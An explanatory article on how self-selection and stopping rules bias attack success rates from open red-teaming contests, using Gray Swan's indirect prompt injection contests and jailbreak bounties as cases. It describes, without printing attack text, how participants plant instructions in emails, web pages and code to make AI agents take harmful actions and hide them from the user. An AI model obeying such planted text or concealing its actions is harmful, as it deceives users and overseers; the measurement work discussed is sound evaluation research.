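# Stopping rules and self-selection bias in crowdsourced human-versus-AI evaluations

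## How open contests between people and AI models produce numbers

Red teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's consent, to find its weaknesses. For an AI model, this usually means trying to make it do something its developer has forbidden. Developers and government institutes open some of this work to outsiders and offer prizes for success. Other contests give people and AI systems the same tasks and rank them on one scoreboard. Both kinds of event produce large counts of attempts and successes, which are then converted into percentages. For example, 2% of attacks on a model might succeed, or the model might do better than 90% of human teams. Readers tend to treat these percentages as facts about the model.

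The people in these events are volunteers who mostly decide for themselves whether to enter, what to try and when to stop. A different group, or the same group with more patience, would have produced different percentages with the same models.

### Three kinds of event

In a red-teaming contest, many people attack a set of models over a fixed period. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest in which 464 people tried to mislead 13 models by planting instructions in emails, web pages and code that the models had to read during a task. Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company that tests models for AI developers, ran it on its public platform, and the UK AI Security Institute and several developers sponsored it. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a much larger, earlier contest, in which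 almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts. Prize pools are growing. The three-week contest offered $40,000, while the one Gray Swan opened in October 2026 offers $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026).

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model past its safety restrictions, and a jailbreak bounty is a standing offer of money for one specified kind of jailbreak. OpenAI runs a bounty for biology (OpenAI, 2026). The company selects participants from applicants, has them sign a non-disclosure agreement, and pays $50,000 for a "universal" jailbreak that defeats its predefined biosafety challenge.

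In a human–AI matchup, people and AI systems work on the same problems. Palisade Research, an AI research group, held one in March 2025 with Hack The Box, a company that hosts hacking competitions. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that 403 teams registered for 48 hours of "capture the flag", a game in which a team proves that it has broken a system by finding a string hidden inside. AI teams ran seven autonomous agents. The 2026 finals of AtCoder, a programming competition, were far less open, because the organisers decided who played, on which problems and for how long. An OpenAI system faced 12 human finalists in the algorithmic division and solved all five problems, two of which none of the humans solved, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).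 OpenAI sponsored the event, and any finalist who beat the AI and came first would have won 600,000 yen, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). The organisers' control makes the comparison fairly clean, but it covers only twelve of the best competitive programmers in the world.

Organisers run open contests because fixed tests become less useful over time. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, contributed to the methods of the Gray Swan analysis. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* explains that real adversaries keep looking for new attacks and fit them to the target, so a list of known attacks becomes less informative as models come to resist it. Human contestants also adapt, and watching them gives evaluators a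 better idea of what a dedicated attacker could find. CAISI argued in an earlier post on its own experiments that evaluations need to be adaptive for this reason.

Palisade had the opposite worry, that a single team might test a model badly and rate it too low. Petrov and Volkov cite a hacking benchmark on which researchers at first reported success rates of up to 40% with GPT-4o. Another team then spent five weeks improving how it used the model and reached 92%. If one team can miss that much, it makes sense to let many teams test the model.

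### Finding failures and measuring how common they are

These arguments all support contests as a way to find failures. In its post, CAISI also suggests that differences in the number of successful attacks people found can inform users about the risk profiles of different models. This claim about frequency needs more support than the claim that contests turn up failures.

Software engineers have argued over the same distinction for decades. In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) distinguish "debug testing", in which testers probe wherever they expect defects so that programmers can fix them, from "operational testing", in which testers draw inputs from the distribution the software will meet in use and wait for failures. Of the two, only operational testing yields a defensible estimate of how often the software will fail, because the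 share of tests that fail in debug testing depends on where the testers chose to look.

Open red-teaming contests are debug testing. Suppose a model mishandles one obscure type of request, which makes up one in a million requests from ordinary users. A contestant discovers the weakness, others hear about it, and 400 of the next 1,000 attempts succeed. The developer can now repair the fault, which is the purpose of the contest. The 40% success rate mostly reflects how quickly the news spread, and doesn't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use or how often a newcomer would break it.

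The features that help contestants discover failures also make the percentage unreliable. Prizes attract people with unusual skill, and free choice lets them concentrate on whatever looks weak. An organiser who wanted a reliable rate would assign people to models and goals at random, fix the number of attempts and forbid contestants to compare notes, but would probably find fewer failures.

Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that one reproduced failure is strong evidence that a model can fail in that way, but a long run of unsuccessful attacks is hardly any evidence that it cannot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also warns that a red team that finds no risks has not shown that the risks are low, and that the team's make-up, its instructions and the number of attack rounds all affect what it finds.

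A clean record can still put an upper limit on a model's failure rate, under stricter conditions. Kaur calculates that if a model fails in 1% of trials, it will get through 299 in a row without failing less than 5% of the time, so such a run is decent evidence that the rate is below 1%. The calculation assumes that the trials are roughly independent, but attempts in a contest usually aren't, because people learn from each attempt before making the next.

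None of this mattered much while red teams reported their findings in words. But evaluators increasingly report the results as rates and use them to rank models. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) trace and criticise this change in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. A few organisers have tried to build measurement into the contest. At the hacking convention DEF CON, the Generative Red Team 2 challenge rewarded participants for showing that a model misbehaved more often than stated in its published documentation. Participants had to collect hundreds of samples to win the higher prizes, according to one contestant's account published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

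### One contestant's evening

Dziemian and colleagues distinguish attempts from submissions, which are both loosely called "attacks". An *attempt* is one try by one participant against one model on one goal. A *submission* is an attempt that the participant chooses to have judged, often after seeing how the model responded. Their contest produced about 272,000 attempts and about 68,000 submissions, so participants submitted about a quarter of their attempts. A *session* is one participant's unbroken stretch of work, which can include several models and goals. The *attack success rate* is the number of successful attacks divided by some count of tries, and it means little unless the reader knows which count was used.

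An imaginary contestant, Ruth, enters a contest with two models, A and B. She begins with model A because it is at the top of the list. Her first nine attempts fail and the tenth works. She tries the same idea once on each of four other goals, and it works on three of them. She submits her four successes and the judges accept them all. She then makes 26 attempts on model B, all of which fail. She submits two near misses, which the judges reject, and then stops. Her session has added 40 attempts, 6 submissions and 4 successes to the organiser's database. Her attack success rate is 10% per attempt, or 67% per submission.

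Ruth entered because she had done well in an earlier contest. Her colleague Paul, a beginner, considered entering but did not. Had he entered and failed 20 times, their joint rate would have been 4 in 60, under 7%. Real contests also lose many people before they compete. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day contest in which 217 of the 504 people who signed up were active. About 34% of the active players solved the last challenge, which is about 15% of those who registered. In Palisade's matchup, the best AI team came 20th, which is in the top 5% of the 403 registered teams but only in the top 13% of the 158 that solved anything. AI teams select themselves as well. Palisade invited nine start-ups that work on AI hacking and none accepted, though one it had not invited asked to join. The pool of entrants also changes over time. Gray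 Swan's chief executive told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack the leading models, because the work has become more technical. A fall in success rates between two contests could therefore come from better models or from a different crowd.

The choice of what to try matters just as much. If Ruth had left out the four extra goals on model A, she would have had one success in 36 attempts, a rate of 3%. Organisers can limit some of this. Dziemian and colleagues gave each contestant a list of models under random false names, with the first selected by default, so that contestants could not choose a model by its developer's reputation. Contestants could still switch models and scenarios at any time. The DEF CON contestant began with a question about a bioweapon, then moved on to common legal misconceptions, found that checking the model's answers on those took close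 reading, and ended up asking about laws that do not exist. The contestant's choice of what to test therefore depended partly on how easily a person could verify a success.

The success rate also depends on when people stop. Had Ruth given up on model A one attempt sooner, she would have finished the evening with no successes in 35 attempts. Had she stopped testing model B after five attempts instead of 26, her overall rate would have been 21%, although neither model would have behaved differently. People stop for many reasons that have little to do with the model's safety. The DEF CON contestant had eight working prompts and wanted to continue, but the model was slow to respond, so the contestant wrote a report and submitted it. A judge replied that a high prize required 20 prompts, and the contestant came back and made 12 more.

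### Why more attempts do not remove bias

A percentage from a contest is an *estimate*. The *estimand* is the exact quantity the evaluator wants to know, such as the chance that a randomly chosen skilled attacker breaks model A on a given goal in one attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues explain the difference with a medical trial. The survival rate among the trial's patients matters as evidence about patients in general, and no one would accept a comparison of two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. They argue that red-teaming researchers often compute the rate first and leave vague what it is meant to estimate.

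The contest's conditions determine much of what its results can estimate. Gray Swan's organisers asked vendors to switch off the extra filters some of them put around their models, and let attackers see the whole conversation before the attack. The contest's rates therefore apply to models without those filters and to well-informed attackers. Dziemian and colleagues themselves warn against reading the absolute rates as measures of security in deployment.

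An estimate can miss its estimand through *sampling error*, which is chance. If the same sort of people made the same sort of choices all over again, the percentage would come out a little different each time. It can also miss through *bias*, the part of the error that would still be there after averaging over all those repetitions. For n independent attempts, each with probability p of success, the typical size of the sampling error is

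√(p(1 − p) / n)

so a hundred times as many attempts makes it ten times smaller. Bias has no such formula with n in it. It depends on who came and what they did, and a larger contest run in the same way draws the same sort of people and lets them do the same things.

Suppose one in five potential attackers is skilled and succeeds in 10% of attempts, while the rest succeed in 2%. If everyone made the same number of attempts, the overall success rate would be 3.6%, which we take as the estimand. But skilled people enjoy the contest and stay longer, so they make 70% of all attempts, and the contest's success rate approaches 7.6%. After 1,000 attempts, a typical 95% confidence interval (a range that allows for sampling error) would run from about 6.0% to 9.2%. After 100,000 attempts, it would run from about 7.4% to 7.8%, which is much narrower but still excludes the estimand.

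Real intervals can be just as narrow. Dziemian and colleagues report a success rate of 4.82% against agents that use software tools, with a 95% interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. The interval is narrow because there were so many attempts. It doesn't account for the possibility that another crowd would have chosen other targets or given up sooner. Kaur therefore treats a sample's size and its resemblance to real use as separate requirements, and an evaluation can meet either without the other.

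The direction of the bias isn't always obvious. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on the models' vulnerability to a single-turn attack, because real attackers would know less about the target. That seems too strong. Well-informed attackers raise the rate, but beginners who waste attempts lower it, as do experts who leave for an easier model just before finding a successful attack, and nobody has measured the net effect.

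If the organiser in the invented example had recorded who made each attempt, and could tell the skilled from the rest, she could calculate a rate for each group and weight the two by their shares of the population, one to four. This would recover the 3.6%, which collecting more attempts without that information would not do. She could not make the same correction for people like Paul, who never entered, unless she assumed that they would have done as well as the beginners who did.

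## Choosing what to estimate and what to divide by

The organiser in the invented example could tell that 7.6% was wrong because she had decided beforehand to estimate the success rate if every potential attacker made the same number of attempts. Many published figures lack that first step, and readers often can't reconstruct it. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed studies of jailbreaks and found that researchers often left the computation of the attack success rate out of the code they released.

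### Writing down the threat model

Chouldechova and colleagues' remedy is to borrow the threat model from computer security, which specifies who the attacker is and what they can do. Their version has three parts. The *success criteria* determine whether a response counts as a failure of the model. The *goal distribution* lists the harmful requests of interest and their weights. The *conditions* cover everything else, such as the attacker's knowledge and resources and how the developer has configured the target. The evaluator also needs a rule for combining the tries at each goal into one result, since one success in fifty tries could count as a success or as a 2% success rate. Together these choices define the estimand, which is an exact probability.

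For a single attempt, the estimand is a weighted average over goals:

α = Σ w(g) · p(g)

Here p(g) is the chance that an attempt at goal g succeeds under the stated conditions, and w(g) is the weight of that goal. In an open contest, participants set the weights without meaning to, because each goal counts in proportion to the number of attempts at it. If 10% of attempts succeed at one goal and 1% at another, the average with equal weights is 5.5%. If participants make 90% of their attempts at the harder goal, the average is 1.9%.

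Real goals differ by more than that. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes a contest in which participants submitted attacking and defending programs instead of typing attacks themselves. In a baseline test, the organisers ran one attacker 50 times on each of 21 scenarios. It succeeded in over 70% of runs on seven scenarios and in under 20% on nine, including three it never broke. The average success rate across scenarios therefore depends heavily on how they are weighted, and the organisers set the weights themselves by running every scenario equally often.

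The success criteria can matter just as much. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, an attack usually had to make the model carry out a harmful action and leave no hint of it in the final reply to the user. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16% of attempts and met the remaining criteria in about 53% of those cases, which gives its published attack success rate of 8.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a published rate of 0.5% and met the remaining criteria in only 23.7% of the cases where it carried out the action, which implies that it did so in roughly 2% of attempts. By the published rates, Gemini was 17 times as vulnerable as Opus. If only the harmful action counted, the ratio would be about eight. A company that reviews every action its agents take may care more about the lower ratio, while a user who reads only the final reply may care more about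 the higher one.

### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. The first, *conceptual coherence*, requires the estimands behind the rates to be comparable. They cite a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own automated jailbreak method and 31% for a rival. The study sampled 392 responses per request for its own method and in effect counted a success if any of them worked, but sampled only one response per request for the rival. The two percentages measure different quantities, so the gap between them doesn't show which method is better.

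The contest's ranking of models has milder problems of this kind. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 ran with "thinking" (writing out reasoning before answering) switched on, while most of the 13 models ran with it off. Three models could not process images, so they faced 29 scenarios instead of 37. The eight they missed involved operating a computer through screenshots, and Gemini's worst results, at 16.2%, were on these scenarios. GPT-5.1 joined the contest halfway through. These differences are unlikely to explain a seventeenfold gap, but they could easily reorder models that are a point apart.

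The same condition applies to comparisons between kinds of task. Dziemian and colleagues report attack success rates of 4.82% for agents that use software tools and 2.51% for coding agents. These rates don't show that coding agents are more resistant to attack, because each kind of agent had its own scenarios and nobody had matched them for difficulty. Chouldechova and colleagues liken such comparisons to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that the coding scenarios were harder to attack because they came from real transcripts.

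The other condition, *measurement validity*, is that the procedure measures the estimand. It can fail when requests labeled harmful are not clearly harmful. One widely used set of 160 "harmful" requests includes a request for tips on adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the set's ten requests on political activities and found that compliance would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, arguably in seven, and clearly not in two. A high success rate on those ten is therefore poor evidence that a model is unsafe.

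It can also fail because of the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack worked. Let TPR be the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. The expected success rate is then

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

If two models have the same true rate of 50%, a judge that is right 80% of the time on both can still score them at 60% and 46%, because it makes different kinds of mistake on each. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a case in which changing the judge reversed a ranking. A rule-based judge put one jailbreak's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge built on ChatGPT put it at 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

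Wrongly accepted failures distort a success rate most when real successes are rare. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, so a rate of 0.5% means about 60 successes. If they submitted a quarter of those attempts, as they did across the contest, a judge that wrongly accepted 1% of failed submissions would account for about 30 of the 60. The real error was probably smaller, because in 39 of the 41 scenarios a program checked whether the model had taken the harmful action. In most scenarios, an AI judge also scored the final reply from 0 to 10. The organisers carried over the pass mark of 7 from earlier contests and did not tune it on this one.

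### Six quantities with one name

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that "attack success rate" is a misleading term in most jailbreak research, where it means the share of *goals* the attacker achieved. In the Gray Swan contests, it usually means the share of *attempts* that worked. At least six quantities are worth distinguishing.

| Quantity | What it divides | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
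| Per attempt | Successes by all attempts | How often does one try by this crowd work? |
| Per submission | Accepted submissions by all submissions | How often is a participant right to think an attack may have worked? |
| Per session | Sessions with a success by all sessions | How likely is one sitting to produce a break? |
| Per person | People with a success by all participants | What share of these people can break the model? |
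| Per goal | Goals achieved at least once by all goals | How much of the list can the whole crowd reach? |
| Within k attempts | Attackers who succeed by try k, by all who have k tries | What can an attacker with a fixed budget expect? |

Ruth, the imaginary contestant, made 14 attempts on model A, at five goals, and achieved four of them. Her success rate is 29% per attempt, 80% per goal and 100% per submission. It is also 100% per session and per person, since she had one session and succeeded at least once in it. If the organiser divided all her successes by her sessions, the result would be 400%, which is an average count, not a probability. The organiser therefore needs to state the numerator as well as the denominator.

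The right quantity to estimate depends on the decision. A developer choosing what to repair needs the list of goals that at least one participant reached, and hardly needs a rate. A company that lets an agent read mail from strangers needs the chance that one hostile message works under its own conditions, with its filters on. Someone worried about a determined attacker needs the chance of success within a stated number of attempts, preferably for skilled people. The per-submission rate is the least useful of the six for judging a model, because participants can raise it by being choosier about what they submit.

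### The indirect prompt injection contest

The contest that Dziemian and colleagues reported in March 2026 shows how much these quantities can differ. The organisers wrote 41 scenarios: 18 for agents that use software tools, 15 for coding agents and 8 for agents that operate a computer. Each scenario was a conversation already under way, with one marked place, such as the body of an email, where the participant could insert text. The model then took a single turn.

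The 464 participants produced 271,588 attempts (which Dziemian and colleagues call "chats"), 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. The success rate was 3.2% per attempt and 12.8% per submission. Both rates are correct, but they are easy to confuse. In the paper's abstract, participants "submitted" 272,000 attempts, so a reader looking for the rate per submission could well divide by 272,000 instead of 67,634.

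Dziemian and colleagues removed duplicates before calculating the per-attempt rate, so a participant who sends the same text to the same model in the same scenario twenty times adds only one to the denominator. The published rate is therefore closer to a rate per distinct attack. It could be higher or lower than the rate per try, depending on whether people mostly repeated texts that had failed or texts that had worked. An attack that worked but that nobody submitted also counts as a failure.

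The totals average 585 attempts and 19 successes per participant, but these averages describe almost nobody because a few dozen people made most of the attempts. The totals also don't give a per-person success rate, which requires the number of participants who succeeded at least once against a given model.

Measuring success per goal changes the comparison between models the most. Participants succeeded in 0.5% of their attempts on Opus 4.5, but they broke it in 13 of the main contest's 37 scenarios, or 35%. They broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Gemini looks 17 times as vulnerable as Opus per attempt, but less than three times as vulnerable per goal. The per-goal rate also can't distinguish between models that reach 100%. DeepSeek V3.1 also reached 100% on the scenarios it could run, though Gemini had the highest per-attempt rate of all 13 models.

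The 12,000 attempts against Opus average about 324 per scenario. If they had been spread evenly and each had had the same 0.5% chance of success, about seven scenarios would have remained unbroken, but participants left 24 unbroken. Either a few scenarios were much easier than the rest or participants concentrated their attempts on a few of them, and probably both happened. In either case, 0.5% is a poor estimate of the chance of success in any particular scenario.

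Other tests of Opus 4.5 give different figures. After the contest, the organisers took 2,679 attacks that had each worked on at least one model and tried them on every model. On Opus, 2.5% of them worked. On a separate Gray Swan benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single "very strong" attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, and an attacker with 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time. The single-attempt rates of 0.5%, 2.5% and 4.7% differ mainly because the attacks differed. The contest's 0.5% includes beginners' first attempts, while the other two rates come from attacks selected for strength.

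### What the 12.7% divides by

Gray Swan's earlier contest ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with 22 models, 44 scenarios released in four weekly waves and $171,800 in prizes. Participants could plant text in material the agent read, as in the later contest, or talk to the agent directly over one or more turns. An AI judge ruled first, and participants could appeal to human experts.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports about 1.8 million attempts and over 62,000 successes, a success rate of 3.4% per attempt. Its table of success rates by type of attack gives an overall figure of 12.7%, nearly four times as high. The text defines the attack success rate as successes divided by "user sessions", but it doesn't define a session or report how many there were, and the table doesn't give a denominator.

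In its own summary of the contest, Gray Swan put the models' success rates between 1.47% and 6.49%. A pooled rate is a weighted average of the models' rates, so it must fall within that range. The 3.4% does, but the 12.7% is too high, so the table must use a different denominator from the one behind the model rates, or a different way of averaging.

If the 12.7% is a simple ratio, 62,000 successes imply a denominator of about 490,000, or 27% of all attempts. Submissions are the most likely denominator, because in the later contest they were 25% of attempts and 12.8% of them succeeded. But sessions of three or four attempts each would fit the figures equally well, and so might an unweighted average over scenarios, if people made most of their attempts at the hard ones. This uncertainty also affects the table's most striking contrast, 27.1% for planted text against 5.7% for direct conversation.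 If the denominator is submissions, part of that gap could exist because participants were choosier about what they submitted in one kind of attack than in the other.

The same contest also produced a figure of 100%, because participants broke every model on every scenario at least once. The summary of Zou's talk *Current State of AI Agent Security* gives both "100% attack success rates", measured per goal, and one violation every 25 chats, or 4%, measured per attempt.

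A per-goal rate of 100% is less surprising given the number of attempts. Divided evenly over 22 models and 44 scenarios, 1.8 million attempts come to roughly 1,900 for each pairing. With that many independent attempts, even a 0.25% chance of success per attempt would produce at least one success 99% of the time. Opus 4.5 faced only about 324 attempts per scenario in the later contest, so the drop from the earlier 100% to its 35% isn't evidence of progress. The similar per-attempt rates of 3.4% and 3.2% aren't evidence of a lack of progress either, because the later contest had different models and scenarios, allowed a single turn and usually demanded concealment.

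### Later rounds in 2026

Gray Swan has continued to run the indirect prompt injection contest. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. The March paper still appears to be the fullest public account of attempts, submissions and successes, as the later work has mainly been published as benchmark scores. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which by late 2026 covered 19 contests and 8.5 million red-teaming conversations, describes the contests as the source of its test attacks. It reports results on chemical and biological misuse as the "chance of a break within one attempt". For help with chemical weapons, that chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026.

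This is better for comparing models because Gray Swan, rather than the crowd, decides which attacks each model faces, and the label includes the attempt budget. The number now estimates how well a model resists attacks that Gray Swan has collected and selected, rather than how often a volunteer succeeds.

Results on indirect prompt injection are now often reported for two budgets, meaning two limits on the number of attempts. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes attack success rates of 0.2% in one attempt and 2.0% within 15 for Claude Opus 5, and 3.1% and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Sol therefore looks about 15 times as vulnerable as Opus 5 with one attempt and 10 times as vulnerable within 15. The quoted passage also compares Sol's rate for one attempt with Opus 5's rate for 15, which looks like the mistake that Chouldechova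 and colleagues warn against. The conclusion that Sol is more vulnerable still holds, because the mismatch favors Sol. Its rate is already higher after one attempt, and more attempts can only raise it.

Reflection AI reports two of the six quantities. Gray Swan tested Reflection's model with an automated attacker that made up to 200 attempts at each scenario, and Reflection gives both the share of attempts that worked and the share of scenarios in which at least one did. Attempts rarely worked in any of these areas, but the attacker eventually succeeded in most scenarios for cyberattacks, influence operations, general harmful content and prompt injection, and in fewer than half for biological and chemical weapons. The per-attempt rate alone would have made the model look about equally safe in all of them.

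## When participants stop at a success or give up: bias and sequential corrections

Stating a rate's denominator isn't enough to make the rate trustworthy, because participants in an open contest decide how many attempts they make. Many stop attacking a goal once they have broken it, since they usually gain little from breaking it again. Others leave after a run of failures. A participant's *stopping rule* is whatever determines when they stop making attempts.

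### Stopping at the first success

Suppose a large group of equally skilled people attack one goal. Each attempt works with probability p = 10%, and everyone keeps going until they succeed. A person who succeeds on attempt N has a personal success rate of 1/N. An organiser who averages these personal rates will get about 26%, rather than the 10% she might expect.

The first few terms of the average show why. One person in ten succeeds immediately and scores 100%, which contributes ten percentage points to the average. Another 9% succeed on their second attempt and score 50%, which adds 4.5 points, and the 8.1% who need three attempts add 2.7. These three groups alone bring the average above 17%, and the remaining participants, nearly three quarters of the total, raise it further because everyone continues until they succeed and so nobody scores zero.

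The chance of needing exactly n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ · p, so the average personal rate is

E[1/N] = Σ (1/n) · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ · p = −p · ln(p) / (1 − p)

where E means the expected value, the sum runs over n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and ln is the natural logarithm. The last step uses the series Σ xⁿ/n = −ln(1 − x), with x = 1 − p. For p = 10% the result is 25.6%. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, use the same calculation as their first example of bias from a stopping rule.

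The exaggeration gets worse as models become harder to break. A true rate of 1% turns into 4.7%, and one of 0.1% turns into 0.69%, almost seven times the true rate. Averaging personal rates therefore makes models look more alike than they are. A model that fails in 10% of attempts is ten times as vulnerable as one that fails in 1%, but their averages, 25.6% and 4.7%, differ by a factor of only 5.5.

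The organiser can avoid all this by dividing total successes by total attempts. This works because of an identity due to Abraham Wald, who developed much of sequential analysis, the statistics of experiments whose size depends on their results. If S is a person's number of successes, then

E[S] = p · E[N]

Whether a person makes attempt i depends only on attempts 1 to i − 1, so attempt i, if made, still succeeds with chance p. Summed over all attempts, the expected number of successes is therefore p times the expected number of attempts. This identity holds for any stopping rule that uses only the past, as long as the expected number of attempts is finite. In the example, 1,000 people would make about 10,000 attempts and have 1,000 successes, so the pooled rate would be close to 10%. The pooled rate is *consistent*, meaning that it approaches the true rate as the data grow.

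From Wald's identity, Shin and colleagues derive a formula for the bias in a personal rate:

bias = −Cov(personal rate, N) / E[N]

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. Among people who stop at their first success, those who made the fewest attempts have the highest rates, so the covariance is negative and the bias is positive. Giving up after failures has the opposite effect. If everyone attacked until their first failure, only lucky people would make many attempts, and at p = 10% the personal rates would average 5.2%.

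Most people presumably do some of both. If everyone stops at a success or after ten failures, the personal rates average 23.5%. If they give up after three failures instead, the average is 17.2%. The pooled rate approaches 10% in both cases.

Shin and colleagues also cover people who move between targets. A "multi-armed bandit" is a row of slot machines whose player uses earlier results to decide which machine to play next, and a contestant who can switch between models is in a similar position. If she goes back to the models that have yielded, each model's success rate comes out too low on average. A rate that starts low by chance tends to stay low because she makes few further attempts on that model, while one that starts high by chance gets diluted by many more attempts. If the organiser then reports only the model with the highest rate, that biases the result upward. When people use results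 to choose which model to target, when to stop and what to report, the net bias can be upward or downward. Their paper *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits* (2019) gives conditions under which the averages are still consistent, so with enough attempts on every model this kind of bias fades.

### Counting to a fixed number of successes

Many goals attract only a few successes, too few for consistency to help much. When participants are identical, ten people who each stop at their first success produce the same data as one person who stops at the tenth. If p is 10%, the pooled rate from those ten successes averages about 11%.

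The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane found an exact correction. Haldane (1945), in *On a method of estimating frequencies*, considered someone who counts trials until the r-th success, which comes on trial N. The obvious estimate is r/N, which is too high on average. The unbiased estimate is

(r − 1) / (N − 1)

The last trial is always a success, because the participant stops there, and Haldane's formula in effect leaves it out. *Inverse Statistical Variates* (1945), a note in *Nature*, describes his use of the idea with a haemacytometer, a chamber for counting blood cells, where the observer stops after counting a fixed number of cells. Statisticians now call the design inverse sampling. If a participant's fifth success comes on the 50th attempt, the estimate is 4/49, or 8.2%, instead of 10%. The standard error, based on Haldane's approximate variance, is 4.3 percentage points, so one person's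 record is still weak evidence.

The formula needs r to be at least 2. For someone who stops at the first success, the only unbiased estimate is 100% if the first attempt worked and 0% if it did not, however many attempts followed. This estimate is useless for judging one person, but its average over a crowd is the share of people who succeeded on their first attempt.

Inverse sampling suits rare successes because its error scales with the success rate. *Asymptotically Optimum Estimation of a Probability in Inverse Binomial Sampling* (Mendo, 2010) cites a proof that when sampling stops at r successes, with r at least 3, the mean squared error of Haldane's estimate of the true rate p is always less than p²/(r − 2). Stopping at 18 successes therefore keeps the typical error below a quarter of the true rate, whether that rate is 10% or 0.1%. However, the number of attempts needed can't be known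 in advance. At the 0.5% success rate per attempt that participants achieved against Claude Opus 4.5, 18 successes would take 3,600 attempts on average.

When participants also give up after failures, the evaluator needs a more general method. Tarafdar, Sultana and Sinha (2020) review one in *Unbiased Sequential Binomial/Trinomial Parameter(s) Estimation*, part of a line of work that goes back to Girshick, Mosteller and Savage in 1946. The evaluator lists every order of successes and failures that would have ended at the participant's totals under the participant's stopping rule. The unbiased estimate of p is the share of those orders that begin with a success. This works because the first attempt happens under any stopping rule, so its result alone is an unbiased estimate of p, and averaging over the possible orders removes much of the randomness of a single attempt.

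One of their examples is a person who stops at three successes or five failures, whichever comes first. Someone who ends with three successes and three failures must have succeeded on the sixth attempt. The other two successes can fall anywhere among the first five attempts, which makes ten orders, and four of them begin with a success. The estimate is 40%, although half of the attempts succeeded. (The published table has 3/5 here, which appears to be a misprint.)

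| Final record | What ended the session | Plain success rate | Unbiased estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 successes, 1 failure | Success | 75% | 67% |
| 3 successes, 2 failures | Success | 60% | 50% |
| 3 successes, 3 failures | Success | 50% | 40% |
| 3 successes, 4 failures | Success | 43% | 33% |
| 2 successes, 5 failures | Failure | 29% | 33% |
| 1 success, 5 failures | Failure | 17% | 20% |

The correction lowers the estimated success rate for people who stopped after a success and raises it for people who stopped after a failure. For example, two people who each made seven attempts get the same estimate even though one succeeded three times and the other twice. This is because both had two successes and four failures after six attempts, and both would have stopped after the seventh whatever its result.

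*Boundary crossing Random Walks, clinical trials and multinomial sequential estimation* (2011) proves that, for a broad class of stopping rules, no other bounded estimate is unbiased. An evaluator who wants an exactly unbiased figure from all the attempts therefore has little choice of method, and must know the stopping rule to calculate it. Volunteers do not report their stopping rules, and some, such as a person who quits because she is tired, may not have one. An organiser can impose a rule on a small panel, but in an open contest the realistic options are the pooled rate and the first attempts.

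### When participants differ in skill

The pooled rate has looked good so far because everyone had the same chance of success. Suppose now that half of the participants have a 50% chance of success on each attempt and half have a 5% chance. The estimand is the average chance over the people who entered, which is 27.5%. As before, everyone continues until their first success.

A skilled participant needs two attempts on average to succeed, and an unskilled one needs 20. Together they produce two successes in an average of 22 attempts, so with equal numbers of each, the pooled rate approaches 2/22, or 9.1%, which is the harmonic mean of their individual rates (50% and 5%). Wald's identity still holds for each person, but pooling weights people by how many attempts they make, and the unskilled make ten times as many.

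The average of personal rates gives everyone equal weight, but each rate is too high for the reason already given. Skilled participants average 69.3% and unskilled participants 15.8%, which makes 42.5% overall. That is more than four times the figure the organiser would get from the other ordinary way of summarising the same log.

Giving up changes both figures again:

| What participants do | Pooled rate | Average of personal rates |
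|---|---|---|
| Everyone makes ten attempts | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| Everyone continues to a first success | 9.1% | 42.5% |
| Everyone stops at a success or after five failures | 18.5% | 39.8% |
| The skilled continue to a success, the unskilled leave after one attempt | 35.0% | 37.2% |

The same people attack the same model in every row. When participants are a little impatient, the pooled rate roughly doubles, from 9.1% to 18.5%, because the unskilled ones record fewer failures before giving up. If they leave after one attempt, the pooled rate is above the true average. The 7.6% in the earlier invented example was too high for the same reason. An evaluator can't tell whether a pooled rate is too high or too low without knowing who made the attempts.

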